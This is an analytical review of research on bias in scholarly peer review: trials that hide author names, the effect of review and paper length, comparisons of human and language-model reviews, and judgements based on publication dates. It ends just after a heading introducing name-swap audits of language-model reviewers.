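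Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found that referees were more critical, and acceptance rates lower, when referees didn't know who the author was. Authors at near-top-ranked universities and at nonacademic institutions had lower acceptance rates under double-blind review. Blinding made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities, colleges or low-ranked universities. According to Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, the acceptance rate fell by more than seven percentage points in some of the groups with lower rates under blinding.

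Later papers don't all describe this result correctly. Howell and colleagues write that blinding significantly reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions, which contradicts Blank's own summary. Tomkins and colleagues are more accurate in writing that authors at mid-tier institutions did better when referees saw their names.

The pattern does not fit well with a simple theory of prestige bias, which would predict the largest loss at the very top. Referees may have recognised the work of leading economists anyway, so removing the names changed little. Names may also matter most for papers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and near-top departments may have submitted more of those. The pattern may also be due to chance, since dividing authors into several ranks makes an uneven result more likely.

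The journal adopted double-blind review anyway. Its editor, Orley Ashenfelter, thought the board had voted for it because the trial showed that the refereeing process affects which papers get published, even though the findings about bias were "ambiguous". Laband quotes this explanation in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* and objects that nobody could tell whether blind referees had chosen better papers unless they knew what became of the rejected ones. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced that it would end double-blind review. Tomkins and colleagues report that the association cited the difficulty of keeping authors anonymous and the loss of information that referees could use, for example to spot conflicts of interest.

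### The WSDM 2017 trial

WSDM, a computer-science conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. When its organisers considered changing this in 2017, Tomkins and colleagues randomly divided 242 reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers received only three reviews. Because every paper went to both groups, no author could complain of being assigned the worse system.

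All reviewers received the same anonymous PDFs. The single-blind group saw authors' names in the conference's reviewing software, where they were probably less prominent than on a title page. Tomkins and colleagues think this more likely made them underestimate the effect than overestimate it. They ended the experiment before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measures individual recommendations, not final decisions.

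Reviewers at such conferences bid for the papers they would like to read before they write any reviews, and seeing names affected their bids. Those who saw names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't) and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. Merton had argued that scientists use names to choose what to read, and these reviewers seem to have done so even though reading papers was part of their job.

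To study the recommendations, Tomkins and colleagues needed an estimate of each paper's quality that names could not have influenced. They used the average rating from its two double-blind reviewers. They then modelled the chance that a single-blind reviewer would give the paper a positive score:

log odds of a positive score = constant + 0.80 × blind quality score + an amount for each label

The odds are the chance of a positive score divided by the chance of a negative one. One label was having a famous author, defined as someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications in all. Top universities were the leading 50 in computer science, and top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook.

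| Label | Papers | Odds multiplier | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |

An odds multiplier of 2.10 raises the probability of a positive review by a factor of less than 2.10. If a paper has a 30% chance of a positive score from a single-blind reviewer when none of these labels applies, its odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.10 for the top-company label gives odds of 0.90, which is a probability of 0.90/1.90, or 47%. The same paper would have a 41% chance with a famous author and a 40% chance with an author from a top university. For a paper that starts at 80%, the top-company label raises the chance only to 89%.

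Average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups of reviewers, so there is no sign that seeing names made these reviewers kinder overall, as it apparently did at the *American Economic Review*. If the multipliers are right, showing names helped some authors at the expense of others.

### Why the WSDM test can raise false alarms

The multipliers depend on how well two blind reviews measure a paper's quality. These reviews are a noisy measure, since the correlation between two blind reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this noise can make the test find a bias where none exists.

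Blind scores contain error, so the average quality of a paper's group still helps predict the paper's own quality, as it would for a reader with a noisy impression of the paper. Suppose papers from top universities average 6 in true quality and the rest average 5, with a variance of 1 within each group and in each reviewer's error. Among papers whose two blind scores average 5.5, those from top universities have an average true quality of about 5.67, because their reviewers are more likely to have scored them too low, while the others average about 5.33. A third reviewer who ignores names will therefore score the top universities' papers a third of a point higher on average, and the WSDM model would attribute that difference to the names.

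More papers don't help, because they only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong answer. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated blind reviewers who agreed much more than those at WSDM, with a correlation of 0.6, and the test still raised too many false alarms. Under plausible conditions, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time could do so at least half the time. The test can also raise too many false alarms if its model has the wrong mathematical form or wrongly treats several reviews by one person as independent.

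Two other objections concern the experiment itself. Single-blind reviewers saw names while bidding, so lenient reviewers might have sought out papers by famous authors. Those papers would then score higher even if names didn't change any reviewer's judgment. This would still disadvantage other authors, but it isn't bias in the sense of one judge treating the same text differently. Even with blind bidding, software that matches papers to reviewers by expertise can match them differently in the two groups.

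Stelmakh and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require an estimate of paper quality. It pairs one single-blind and one double-blind reviewer of the same paper and keeps only the pairs that disagree. If names have no effect, the reviewer who saw them should be the one recommending acceptance about as often for famous authors as for unknown ones. The test discards data because each reviewer can appear in only one pair and pairs that agree are dropped. WSDM's 242 reviewers would supply at most 121 pairs, even before dropping those that agree.

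Stelmakh and colleagues did not try to prove or disprove the biases reported at WSDM. Their criticism does not undermine the difference in the number of bids, which comes from directly comparing two randomly chosen groups. The multipliers are less secure. A rough calculation, which treats the model as linear and takes one label at a time, suggests that noise alone could produce the whole top-university multiplier if blind reviewers rated those papers about 0.6 standard deviations above the rest. For top companies, the difference would have to be about 0.9. Those differences are large, but smaller ones would still explain part of the effect.

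### Random assignment at a neuroscience conference

A later trial, *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025), avoided most of these problems. It covered 657 submissions to Cosyne 2020, a computational neuroscience conference. Uchida randomly chose which of the 245 reviewers would see authors' names, then randomly assigned each submission to two reviewers who saw names and two who didn't, all from its subfields. Reviewers read a two-page summary and gave a score from 1 to 10. Those who saw names weren't told where the authors worked, so they had to know or look it up.

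| Applicant | Average score with names | Average score without names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding names lowered the scores of senior applicants and those at top institutions, and barely changed the scores of others. Names seem to have helped some people more than they hurt the rest. The gap between students and non-students fell from 0.53 to 0.18 points, and the gap between top and other institutions fell from 0.79 to 0.54. After correction for the number of traits Uchida tested, the p-values are 0.07 for students and 0.18 for institutions, so the evidence is fairly good for the student result but only suggestive for the institution result.

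Most of the institution gap remained when reviewers couldn't see names, so papers from top institutions probably did seem better from their text alone. If papers from top universities had a similar advantage at WSDM, the noise problem would account for about half of the measured effect of a top university there, and the multiplier would fall from 1.58 to roughly 1.25.

Uchida notes that the institutions that lost most from blinding at Cosyne ranked from 6th to 20th, which resembles Blank's result for near-top universities. The differences between these narrower rank groups were not statistically significant, but finding a similar pattern in another field 30 years later makes it a little less likely that Blank's result was a fluke.

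Uchida could also answer Laband's question about which system chooses better papers, because the data include what happened to rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. If the conference had used only blind scores, the acceptance gap between students and others would have fallen from 12 percentage points to 1. Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers would have selected had about as many citations as those that reviewers who saw names would have selected. The data rule out an average difference of more than about five citations. Citations partly reflect fame, which should have favoured the choices of reviewers who saw names, so the similar citation counts are encouraging for blind review.

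In a second experiment at the same conference, Uchida asked reviewers to predict each paper's citations, publication and quality as a talk. Wrong beliefs about quality explained some of the student gap, but more of it came from other aims, especially getting good talks, which reviewers expected more from senior researchers. Neither explained the gap between institutions, which Uchida thinks is consistent with a simple preference for top-ranked ones. This interpretation rests on ruling out the other explanations, so the gap could also reflect a motive that the questions didn't cover.

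Tim Pleskac and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 530 conference submissions. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, they report that reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior coauthors, but also papers whose first author was a PhD student or research scientist. At Cosyne, by contrast, students did worse when reviewers saw names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, which they attribute partly to noise in the ratings. Blinded and unblinded ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well.

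### Authors' countries at Functional Ecology

Journal trials usually have each paper reviewed either with or without its authors' names, so they need many papers. One early trial at a paediatrics journal had only 57. According to Snodgrass, authors with more previous articles got better scores from blinded reviewers, but not from reviewers who knew who they were. A bias towards established authors would produce the opposite pattern, but the sample was too small to give this result much weight.

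The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a far larger trial from 2019 to 2022. It required all authors to submit anonymous manuscripts, then added a title page with their details to a randomly chosen half. Authors therefore couldn't know which half they would be in when they removed identifying details from the text. Of 3,739 submissions, 1,432 went to reviewers.

Fox, Meyer and Aimé (2023) conclude in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* that hiding authors' identities reduces bias. Fox explained in STM Publishing News' *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year British Ecological Society trial* that authors from higher-income or English-speaking countries benefited significantly when reviewers could identify them. Blinding did not change the gap between men and women.

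An author's country is only a rough proxy for prestige. Reviewers may associate wealthy countries with well-equipped laboratories, or feel more comfortable with authors whose background resembles their own. The trial is therefore strong evidence that identity affects reviews at a working journal, but weaker evidence that an author's reputation does. In response to the trial, the British Ecological Society, which publishes the journal, announced in *Switching to double-anonymous peer review* (2023) that all its remaining journals would move to double-blind review.

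### Internet standards by "et al."

Authors' names are sometimes left out by accident. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the volunteer body that develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone can propose a standard, and in the early 2000s the IETF announced each proposal in an email that listed its authors. When clerical staff were busy, usually just before a meeting, they often replaced some of the names with "et al." Readers could still find every author on the first page of the proposal.

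Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit as a natural experiment. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a role much like editing a journal. They measured how much the publication rate fell when "et al." hid a chair's name, then subtracted the fall when it hid only authors who had never been chairs. The subtraction was needed because proposals with shortened lists were sent in during a rush and might also have been less polished.

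Simcoe and Waguespack first estimated that names in the emails explained up to two-thirds of the difference in publication rates between high- and low-status authors. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), raised this to as much as three-quarters. The effect disappeared for proposals that a working group had already taken up, which people were going to read anyway. Proposals with a chair's name in the email also drew more discussion and went through more revisions.

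This suggests that the names helped mainly by attracting attention. Engineers received about 80 new or revised proposals a week and could not read them all. A familiar name led them to open a proposal, and their comments may then have improved it. An experiment in which each reviewer judges one assigned manuscript would miss this effect.

The estimate is fragile, however, because it relies on only 127 proposals in which "et al." hid a chair's name. The IETF published about 7% of proposals of this kind. At that rate, about nine of the 127 would have succeeded, and a difference of two or three would change the result considerably. Chairs whose names were hidden may also have been listed later because they had contributed less. Simcoe and Waguespack acknowledge that an author's position could matter, but had too few cases to estimate its effect precisely.

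Simcoe and Waguespack also asked whether the chairs deserved the attention. If chairs had an easier path to publication, their published proposals should have been weaker. Other IETF documents cited the chairs' proposals more often than other people's, while patents and academic articles cited both about equally often. They tentatively conclude that the names carried real information about quality. Citations from patents and academic articles are the better test, since engineers within the IETF had reasons to flatter a chair, and they suggest that the chairs' published work was about as good as anyone else's.

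### Before and after a change of rules

When a conference or journal starts hiding names for everyone, researchers get a large sample without running an experiment, but they lose the control group. For example, the journal *Behavioral Ecology* switched to double-blind review in 2001, and the share of its papers with a female first author then rose. Tomkins and colleagues recount that critics pointed out the share rose similarly over the same period at comparable journals that hadn't switched.

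The study of American Heart Association abstracts by Ross and colleagues (2006) has the same weakness. American and prestigious institutions had a smaller advantage after the conference switched to blinded review. Blinding is a natural explanation, but abstracts from elsewhere might also have been improving, or the conference might have attracted a different mix of submissions or recruited different reviewers. A comparison with a similar meeting that kept names visible throughout would have helped to rule out these other explanations.

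SIGMOD, a database conference, adopted double-blind review in 2001, and two analyses of the same data reached opposite conclusions about the change. One used means and found essentially no effect on how many papers the conference's most prolific authors published there, while the other used medians and found an effect. Snodgrass suggests that the data were too coarse to settle the matter, because they were yearly counts of published papers and didn't account for how many papers each person had submitted.

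ICLR, the machine-learning conference, moved to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Information Matters, 2022) concludes that hiding names helped to reduce bias, though it may also have increased disagreement among reviewers. ICLR later changed its rating scale too, and the article suggests that scales might be an even more important remedy than blinding. The new scale complicates any comparison that spans both changes. For instance, a reviewer's half-point bonus for a famous name may show up on a ten-point scale but vanish on one with only four possible scores.

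*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR 2026 papers that had a preprint before reviewing began, so that reviewers could find the authors' names, with papers that had no preprint until after the decisions. Zhao and colleagues ranked institutions in ten tiers and used the average tier of each paper's authors. Ratings rose by 0.071 points per tier for papers with an early preprint and by 0.050 for the others. Between the bottom and top tiers, this difference adds up to about 0.19 points, on a scale where the possible scores are two points apart. The difference was statistically significant, but it was smaller and not significant when they used only the first author's institution.

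Authors choose whether to post a preprint, and that choice could produce the same pattern. If better-known groups post early only the papers they think are good, while lesser-known groups post whatever they have, ratings will rise more steeply with reputation among preprints than among other papers, even if no reviewer looks up who wrote them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found a larger prestige gap where a preprint had identified the authors. The gap appeared in area chairs' decisions on borderline papers but not in the reviewers' scores. The two results are compatible, since a difference of 0.19 points across the whole range of institutions would be hard to detect among papers chosen for having similar scores. In both studies the effect is much smaller than in Huber's experiment, as expected when reviewers have to look for the name themselves.

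### When authors choose, and when names become public

Some publishers let authors decide whether to hide their names. Nature's journals have offered this option since 2015, and McGillivray and De Ranieri (2018) found that about 12% of authors chose it. Authors at less prestigious institutions were more likely to choose it, and papers under double-blind review did worse.

This doesn't mean that hiding a name hurts a paper. Double-blind papers already did worse at the editors' first decision, before any reviewer had read them, so blinding the reviewers can't explain that part of the gap. The papers may have been weaker on average, or editors, who still knew the names, may have taken the request for anonymity as a bad sign. Because authors chose their own type of review, the comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

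Opt-in blinding is also a poor remedy. Fox and colleagues point out that authors from higher-income and English-speaking countries, who gain most from having their names seen, are the least likely to hide them, so their advantage remains. If reviewers learn that well-known authors rarely ask for anonymity, they can take a missing name as a sign of lower status.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is instead making submissions to its 2027 edition public, with their authors' names. The programme committee justifies the policy in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) by saying that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of the effect on well-known and unknown authors.

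A simple comparison with earlier years won't isolate the effect of names, because the conference also limited authors to five submissions, required a video explaining each paper, and allowed both authors and reviewers to use AI. Its public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous editions received. To measure the effect separately, the organisers would have to hide names from a random half of the reviewers, which is difficult when anyone can look up the list.

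## Studies of length and date in human judgement

Even when an author's name is hidden, a reviewer can see how long a text is, and anyone assessing published work can usually see when it appeared. There is a good randomised trial on length, but it used reviews, not papers. The evidence on dates is thinner, and much of it comes from students or from judgements unrelated to research.

### Padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022

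Conferences often ask people to rate reviews, either to reward good reviewers or to find out whether a new policy has improved reviewing. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such ratings depend on a review's length, in a trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care to add nothing useful. They began each box on the review form with a sentence repeating the box's heading, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the multiple-choice answers in words, and copied in the paper's abstract. The original reviews averaged 268 words and the padded ones 755.

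The 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their reviewing, and none had seen the original reviews. Each evaluator received one paper and either the short or the long version, chosen at random, of one review of it. They knew that the organisers were studying how people evaluate reviews, but not that they were studying the effect of length. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7, then rated their agreement with four statements about it from −2 to 2.

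| Question | Scale | Increase in mean score from padding | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all the required aspects | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its evaluations well | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 59% |
| Shows adequate understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 57% |

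The mean overall score was 4.29 for padded reviews and 3.73 for the originals. The last column shows how often the padded version scored higher when two evaluators saw different versions of the same review. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean that padding had no effect. All the differences are statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the overall figure is 60% to 69%.

On the scale used earlier for experiments with names, 64% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.5, close to the 0.6 for a Nobel laureate's name over no name in Huber's experiment. Goldberg and colleagues also used a separate set of evaluations from the same conference to estimate how much reviews vary in underlying quality, and their figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Padding therefore raised a review's score by nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would lift an average review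 to the expected score of one that is better than about 77% of reviews.

The evaluators could be defended on the grounds that longer reviews are better on average. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which journal articles that had received longer reviews went on to get more citations. But these evaluators had at most a few pages to read, so they had little need to use length as a hint of quality. If they skimmed, the result shows how people rate reviews in practice, which is still a problem for anyone using the ratings.

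A better objection is that some of the padding might count as content. The largest effect was on coverage, and a form with every box filled looks more complete. Evaluators may also have given credit for a fuller summary, even though its text came from the abstract. But this objection can't easily explain why they found the padded reviews more constructive, since an author can't act on a repeated heading. They may have formed a better general impression of the longer review and let it affect every answer, much as Huber and colleagues suspected with Smith's name.

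The 124 evaluators who had served as meta-reviewers, overseeing the reviewing of other papers, also rated padded reviews higher, by 0.39 points compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers. The intervals overlap heavily, so the two groups may not differ.

The trial has some limits. Evaluators volunteered and knew they were in a study, and their ratings had no consequences. Goldberg and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling evaluators while keeping the same ten reviews, so the intervals don't reflect how much the effect might vary among other reviews. The original reviews were also short, and padding might help less when a review is already 600 words long. The trial tested only one amount of padding.

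The result also can't be applied directly to papers. Evaluators may see a long review as a sign of the reviewer's effort, whereas a long paper mostly makes more work for its referees. In a sample of 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, the average paper had about 15,300 words including its appendix. Padding it by the same proportion as the NeurIPS reviews would add about 28,000 words, which a referee would probably object to. A few extra pages might still help a paper, but this trial didn't test that.

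### Longer papers, acceptance and citations

The evidence on papers themselves is observational. In *Citations increase with manuscript length, author number, and references cited*, Fox, Paine and Sauterey (2016) examined papers published in 32 ecology journals from 2009 to 2012. Longer papers got more citations, and the estimated relationship was positive in every journal. They also report evidence from various fields that, within a journal, referees review longer papers more positively. Most leading ecology journals nevertheless say they prefer or require short manuscripts.

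Longer papers can receive many more citations. Stanek (2008), in *How long should an astronomical paper be to increase its Impact?*, counted citations to about 30,000 papers in four astronomy journals. The median rose from 6 citations for papers of two or three pages to about 50 for papers of around 50 pages. Hasan and Breunig (2020), in *Article Length and Citation Outcomes*, estimated that a 1% increase in length raises citations by 0.55% in the top five economics journals. At that rate, a paper twice as long gets about 46% more citations, but about 27% fewer per page.

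The most obvious explanation is that longer papers contain more. Economists whom Hasan and Breunig surveyed suggested that the longer articles may do better because they include both a theory and an empirical test. Hasan and Breunig interpret their estimate as causal only "conditional on average quality per page", so it describes the effect of adding pages as good as the existing ones. Padding lowers the average quality, so even if their estimate is right, it doesn't show that anyone rewards length for its own sake.

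The type of article also matters. Stanek found that four-page papers in two of the astronomy journals had more citations than papers of five to ten pages. Many of these four-page papers were Letters, a format for brief reports of timely results. If journals reserve a short format for results they consider urgent, short papers can attract more citations because of what they report.

Editors' choices also affect how citations relate to length among published papers, so citations to these papers can't show whether editors favour long papers or penalise them. Suppose long and short submissions are equally good on average, but an editor with few pages to spare accepts short papers that score above 6 and long papers only if they score above 7. The published long papers will then be better on average, and will probably get more citations, even though the editor is biased against length.

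Higher referee scores for longer submissions don't by themselves show a bias toward length, because a thorough author may write both a longer paper and a better one. Published length is also partly a result of reviewing, since referees often ask for extra analyses. A researcher who finds that accepted papers are longer therefore needs to know their length at submission.

*Page Limits on Economics Articles* (Card and DellaVigna, 2014) reports that the median paper in the top five economics journals became nearly four times as long over four decades. In 2008 the *American Economic Review* introduced a 40-page limit on submissions. The number of new papers it received didn't change, and authors shortened and reformatted their manuscripts to comply. Page count is a poor measure of length because reformatting can reduce it without removing a word. The limit also applied to every submission at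 once, so we can't tell from it how one referee would have judged the same paper at two lengths.

To isolate length, an experimenter would have to pad papers as Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews, with filler plausible enough for a real manuscript.

### Comparing human reviews with model-written ones

The NeurIPS result matters more now that people compare reviews by researchers with reviews by language models. At AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, every main-track paper received one review clearly labelled as AI-written. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The models' reviews were much longer than the human reviews.

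| Reviewer | Mean words, ICLR 2026 | Mean words, *Nature Communications* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2,579 | 913 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 992 |
| Human reviewers | 454 | 550 |

Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the instructions. Fichtl and colleagues had the models write each field of the ICLR review form separately, but asked for a single report for *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's reviews were 7.6 times as long as human ones for ICLR and 2.4 times as long for *Nature Communications*. The padded reviews at NeurIPS were 2.8 times as long as the originals, so a model-written review can easily have at least as large a length advantage.

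Unlike the NeurIPS padding, the extra text contains real criticisms. At ICLR, GPT-5 raised a median of 36 separate concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. Dividing the average word counts by these medians gives about 96 words per concern for GPT-5 and 41 for human reviewers.

To see how useful the extra points were, Fichtl and colleagues pooled the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified in each paper and calculated the share that each review covered. GPT-5's reviews covered 52%, while a typical human review covered 27% of the weaknesses named by that paper's other reviewers. The researchers then limited every review to the number of concerns a human reviewer typically raised for that paper, averaging over all possible selections. With this limit, GPT-5 was only about as good as a human reviewer.

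Both comparisons are useful. An author who reads all of GPT-5's review learns about more of the problems, and valuing that is not a bias. By the adjusted figure, GPT-5's individual points were no more likely than a human reviewer's to match what other experts had noticed. If people rate the two reviews for quality, their ratings will combine the value of the additional points with any credit they give for length alone.

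Authors are especially unreliable judges of reviews of their own papers, because they also like favourable reviews. In a separate part of their study, Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were of similar length, and people other than the authors had rated them about equally good. Authors still rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher, more than twice the effect of padding. The models in Fichtl's study gave high scores as well as writing long reviews. GPT-5 gave the ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, and the other two models averaged 7.9, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. An author who prefers GPT-5's review to a human one may be responding to its praise and length rather than its quality.

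The same problem affects trials that use ratings of reviews to judge new reviewing policies. If a conference gives its reviewers an AI assistant and their reviews become longer, evaluators may report an improvement even if the assistant added only filler.

### New dates and new ideas

In ordinary peer review, recency bias can have little effect because every submission is new. Dates matter more when people assess published work, for instance when a hiring committee reads a candidate's papers, a government ranks universities, or a student chooses between two conflicting sources.

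A recent paper, such as a replication published in 2026, may contain no new idea. Reviewers could therefore favour recent papers and still be hard on novel ones. For example, a referee could demand citations to this year's papers and then reject the manuscript because its idea is too strange. A strong paper with a novel idea can lose out because reviewers trust their own reading of it less, as they do when a paper's methods are unfamiliar. Reviewers may also apply stricter standards to claims that contradict what they believe.

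A paper's date is legitimate evidence about its novelty, and it can favour older work. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, argue that expert assessors can be expected to consider the date, because the earlier of two otherwise equal papers on a topic will tend to be more important. The earlier paper may have opened the subject that the later one refined. An assessor would have good reason to call a text from 2005 more original than an identical one from 2025.

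The newer date has the advantage when someone is deciding what to believe today, so whether preferring newer work is a mistake depends on the question the judge is answering.

### Students, chocolate and old trees

In *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts?*, Eika and Sandnes (2022) asked 148 technology students at Oslo Metropolitan University which of two conflicting research claims they trusted, showing them only the claims and their references. Of the 145 who gave complete answers, 118 were undergraduates and only seven were PhD students. In one question, "Chen (1968)" found that a treatment did not slow cancer, while "Wang (2018)" found it very effective, and each paper had 23 citations.

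Most students placed more trust in the newer reference. Of the six features tested, only the number of citations had a larger effect. When Eika and Sandnes asked them directly, the students also said they relied more on the date than on the number of authors or the origin of the authors' names.

This is fairly good evidence that students use dates when they have little other information, but it doesn't establish a bias. Cancer research changed a great deal between 1968 and 2018, and someone forced to choose between two unread papers could sensibly choose the later one. In the example, the newer paper also reported the more hopeful result, which might have been why a student chose it. Only three questions were about dates, and each compared papers published several decades apart, so the answers don't show how students would choose between papers published two or three years apart.

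Eika and Sandnes acknowledge that their design exaggerated the influence of references by telling students to ignore the substance of the claims. They cite work by Bråten and colleagues in which students who could read the documents gave more weight to content than to publication date. Practising researchers, who know more about a subject and can judge the methods, might rely on the date even less.

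In other settings, people prefer what is old. Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall ran five experiments, published in 2010, in which they varied how long something was said to have existed. According to the University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?*, participants rated a university degree requirement and acupuncture more highly when they believed each had been in use longer. They also found a painting more pleasing, and a live oak tree more beautiful, when they thought it was older.

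The fifth experiment gives the clearest evidence that this preference need not depend on reasoning. All the participants tasted the same chocolate, but half heard that the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half heard 73 years. The second group rated it higher. When asked to explain their ratings, participants mentioned qualities such as taste and texture, and nobody mentioned the brand's age.

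These results don't necessarily conflict with the students' answers. A medical practice that has lasted for centuries has had many chances to fail, so its age is some evidence that it works. A paper's age isn't similar evidence, because libraries keep old papers whether or not anyone still believes them. The chocolate experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants could taste the chocolate. None of the five experiments involved scientific papers, and a scientist's liking for old paintings may not extend to old data.

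People can also come to prefer newer things without believing that newness matters. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* explains that people tend not to retry something after a bad experience, so they never find out if it was just bad luck. Suppose that each experience of a product is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average value is 0. After one try, people's average estimate is also 0. Those who had a bad experience stop with an estimate of −1, while the others try again and end up with an average estimate of 0.5. The overall average is now −0.25. An equally good new product that everyone has tried only once still has an average estimate of 0, so it looks better.

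Two experiments, with 769 and 805 participants, supported this model. The model might apply to research when someone gives up on a method or a journal after one disappointing paper. It applies less well to referees, who have to assess the manuscript they are assigned and usually haven't read it before.

### Evidence from experts

In Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade published work for originality, significance and rigour, and the results affect how much public funding universities receive. *The Metric Tide* (2015), a report by HEFCE, which then funded English universities, analysed the 2014 exercise's scores for nearly 149,000 outputs published between 2008 and 2013. Grades ran from unclassified, counted here as 0, to four stars.

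Outputs from 2008, the oldest in the analysis, received an average grade of 2.95, compared with 2.9 (to one decimal place) for all years. The panels therefore graded the oldest work about the same as the rest, with no sign of a general penalty for age.

But researchers and their universities chose which work to submit. They submitted about 21,000 outputs from 2008 and about 28,000 from 2012, so they may have been choosier about older papers. If the 2008 papers were better on average, equal grades could hide a small preference for newer work. The papers also span only six years, and many researchers would regard all of them as recent.

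In HEFCE's statistical models, papers from 2008 had significantly lower odds of a four-star grade than papers from 2013 in four of the 36 subject areas, after adjustment for citations and other measures. The older papers had had five more years to collect citations, so a 2008 paper with the same number of citations as a 2013 paper was probably less influential. If so, a lower grade for the 2008 paper would not be a sign of bias.

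HEFCE also found that the correlation between citation counts and REF grades fell from 0.38 for papers from 2008 to 0.15 for papers from 2013. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) attributes this to people having had longer to read and cite the older papers. The decline therefore comes from the citation counts, and doesn't mean that the panels judged old and new papers differently.

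The age of the papers researchers cite is also one sign of how they use older work. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy describes a study that measured the share of citations going to papers from the previous five years. The share generally rose from 1900 to 1955, except during the two world wars, and then fell substantially. A later analysis, which used a ten-year window, found that the decline continued until 2014 in nearly every field.

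The share of references that go to recent work has fallen because references to older work have grown in number, while those to recent work have changed little. If a typical paper once cited ten recent papers and ten older ones, and now cites ten recent and twenty older, the recent share has fallen from a half to a third without any loss of interest in recent work.

One explanation for the shift towards citing older papers is that older discoveries were bigger. Another is that scientists are now older on average and know the older literature better, so they cite it themselves and ask for it when they review other people's papers. Clancy notes that both could be true. The second would be a bias towards familiar work, which happens to be older. Patents provide a partial check because inventors have less reason to please senior academics. Their citations have also shifted towards older papers.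 Patents that cite research averaged about four citations to papers from the previous five years around 2000, but fewer than 3.5 by 2015. This makes it less likely that academic habits explain the whole trend.

In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen surveyed scientists, showing them pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asking which was more important. Nanopolitan (2018) reports that 93 physicists compared 1,370 pairs. For each decade, Collison and Nielsen calculated the probability that a random discovery from it would be judged more important than one from another decade.

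Physicists favoured discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics transformed the field, and rated later decades lower. But chemists and life scientists rated the second half of the twentieth century above the first. A strong general preference for old or new work should have pushed ratings in all three fields in the same direction. The disagreement suggests that the scientists were responding mainly to the history of their own fields, though a weaker preference may also have affected their ratings.

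The survey covers only discoveries that had already won a Nobel Prize, and it provides little evidence about recent work. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen's explanation that their graph stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the prize. Older discoveries have also had longer to prove useful and enter textbooks, so scientists may rank them higher because they know more about their consequences.

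The Nobel committees increasingly reward older work. Before the 1970s, about 90% of the papers behind the science prizes had appeared in the 20 years before the award, but by 2015 the figure was closer to 50%. The committees may think less of recent discoveries, or they may be working through a backlog of older ones while the discoverers are still alive.

None of these researchers gave experts the same manuscript under different dates, although others have tested language models with date labels. A trial with human experts would need a text whose references and data were plausible for both dates. The experts should also rate separately how original the work was when it appeared and how far readers should rely on it now. An older date could reasonably raise the first rating and lower the second, and a single quality score would hide both effects.

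## Tests that swap names in front of language-model reviewers

Researchers have run several name-swap tests, often called audits, on language models. In most, the models favoured well-known authors or institutions. The effect ranged from barely measurable to about as large as the effect of the Nobel laureate's name in Huber's experiment. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

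### Sixteen institutions and nine models

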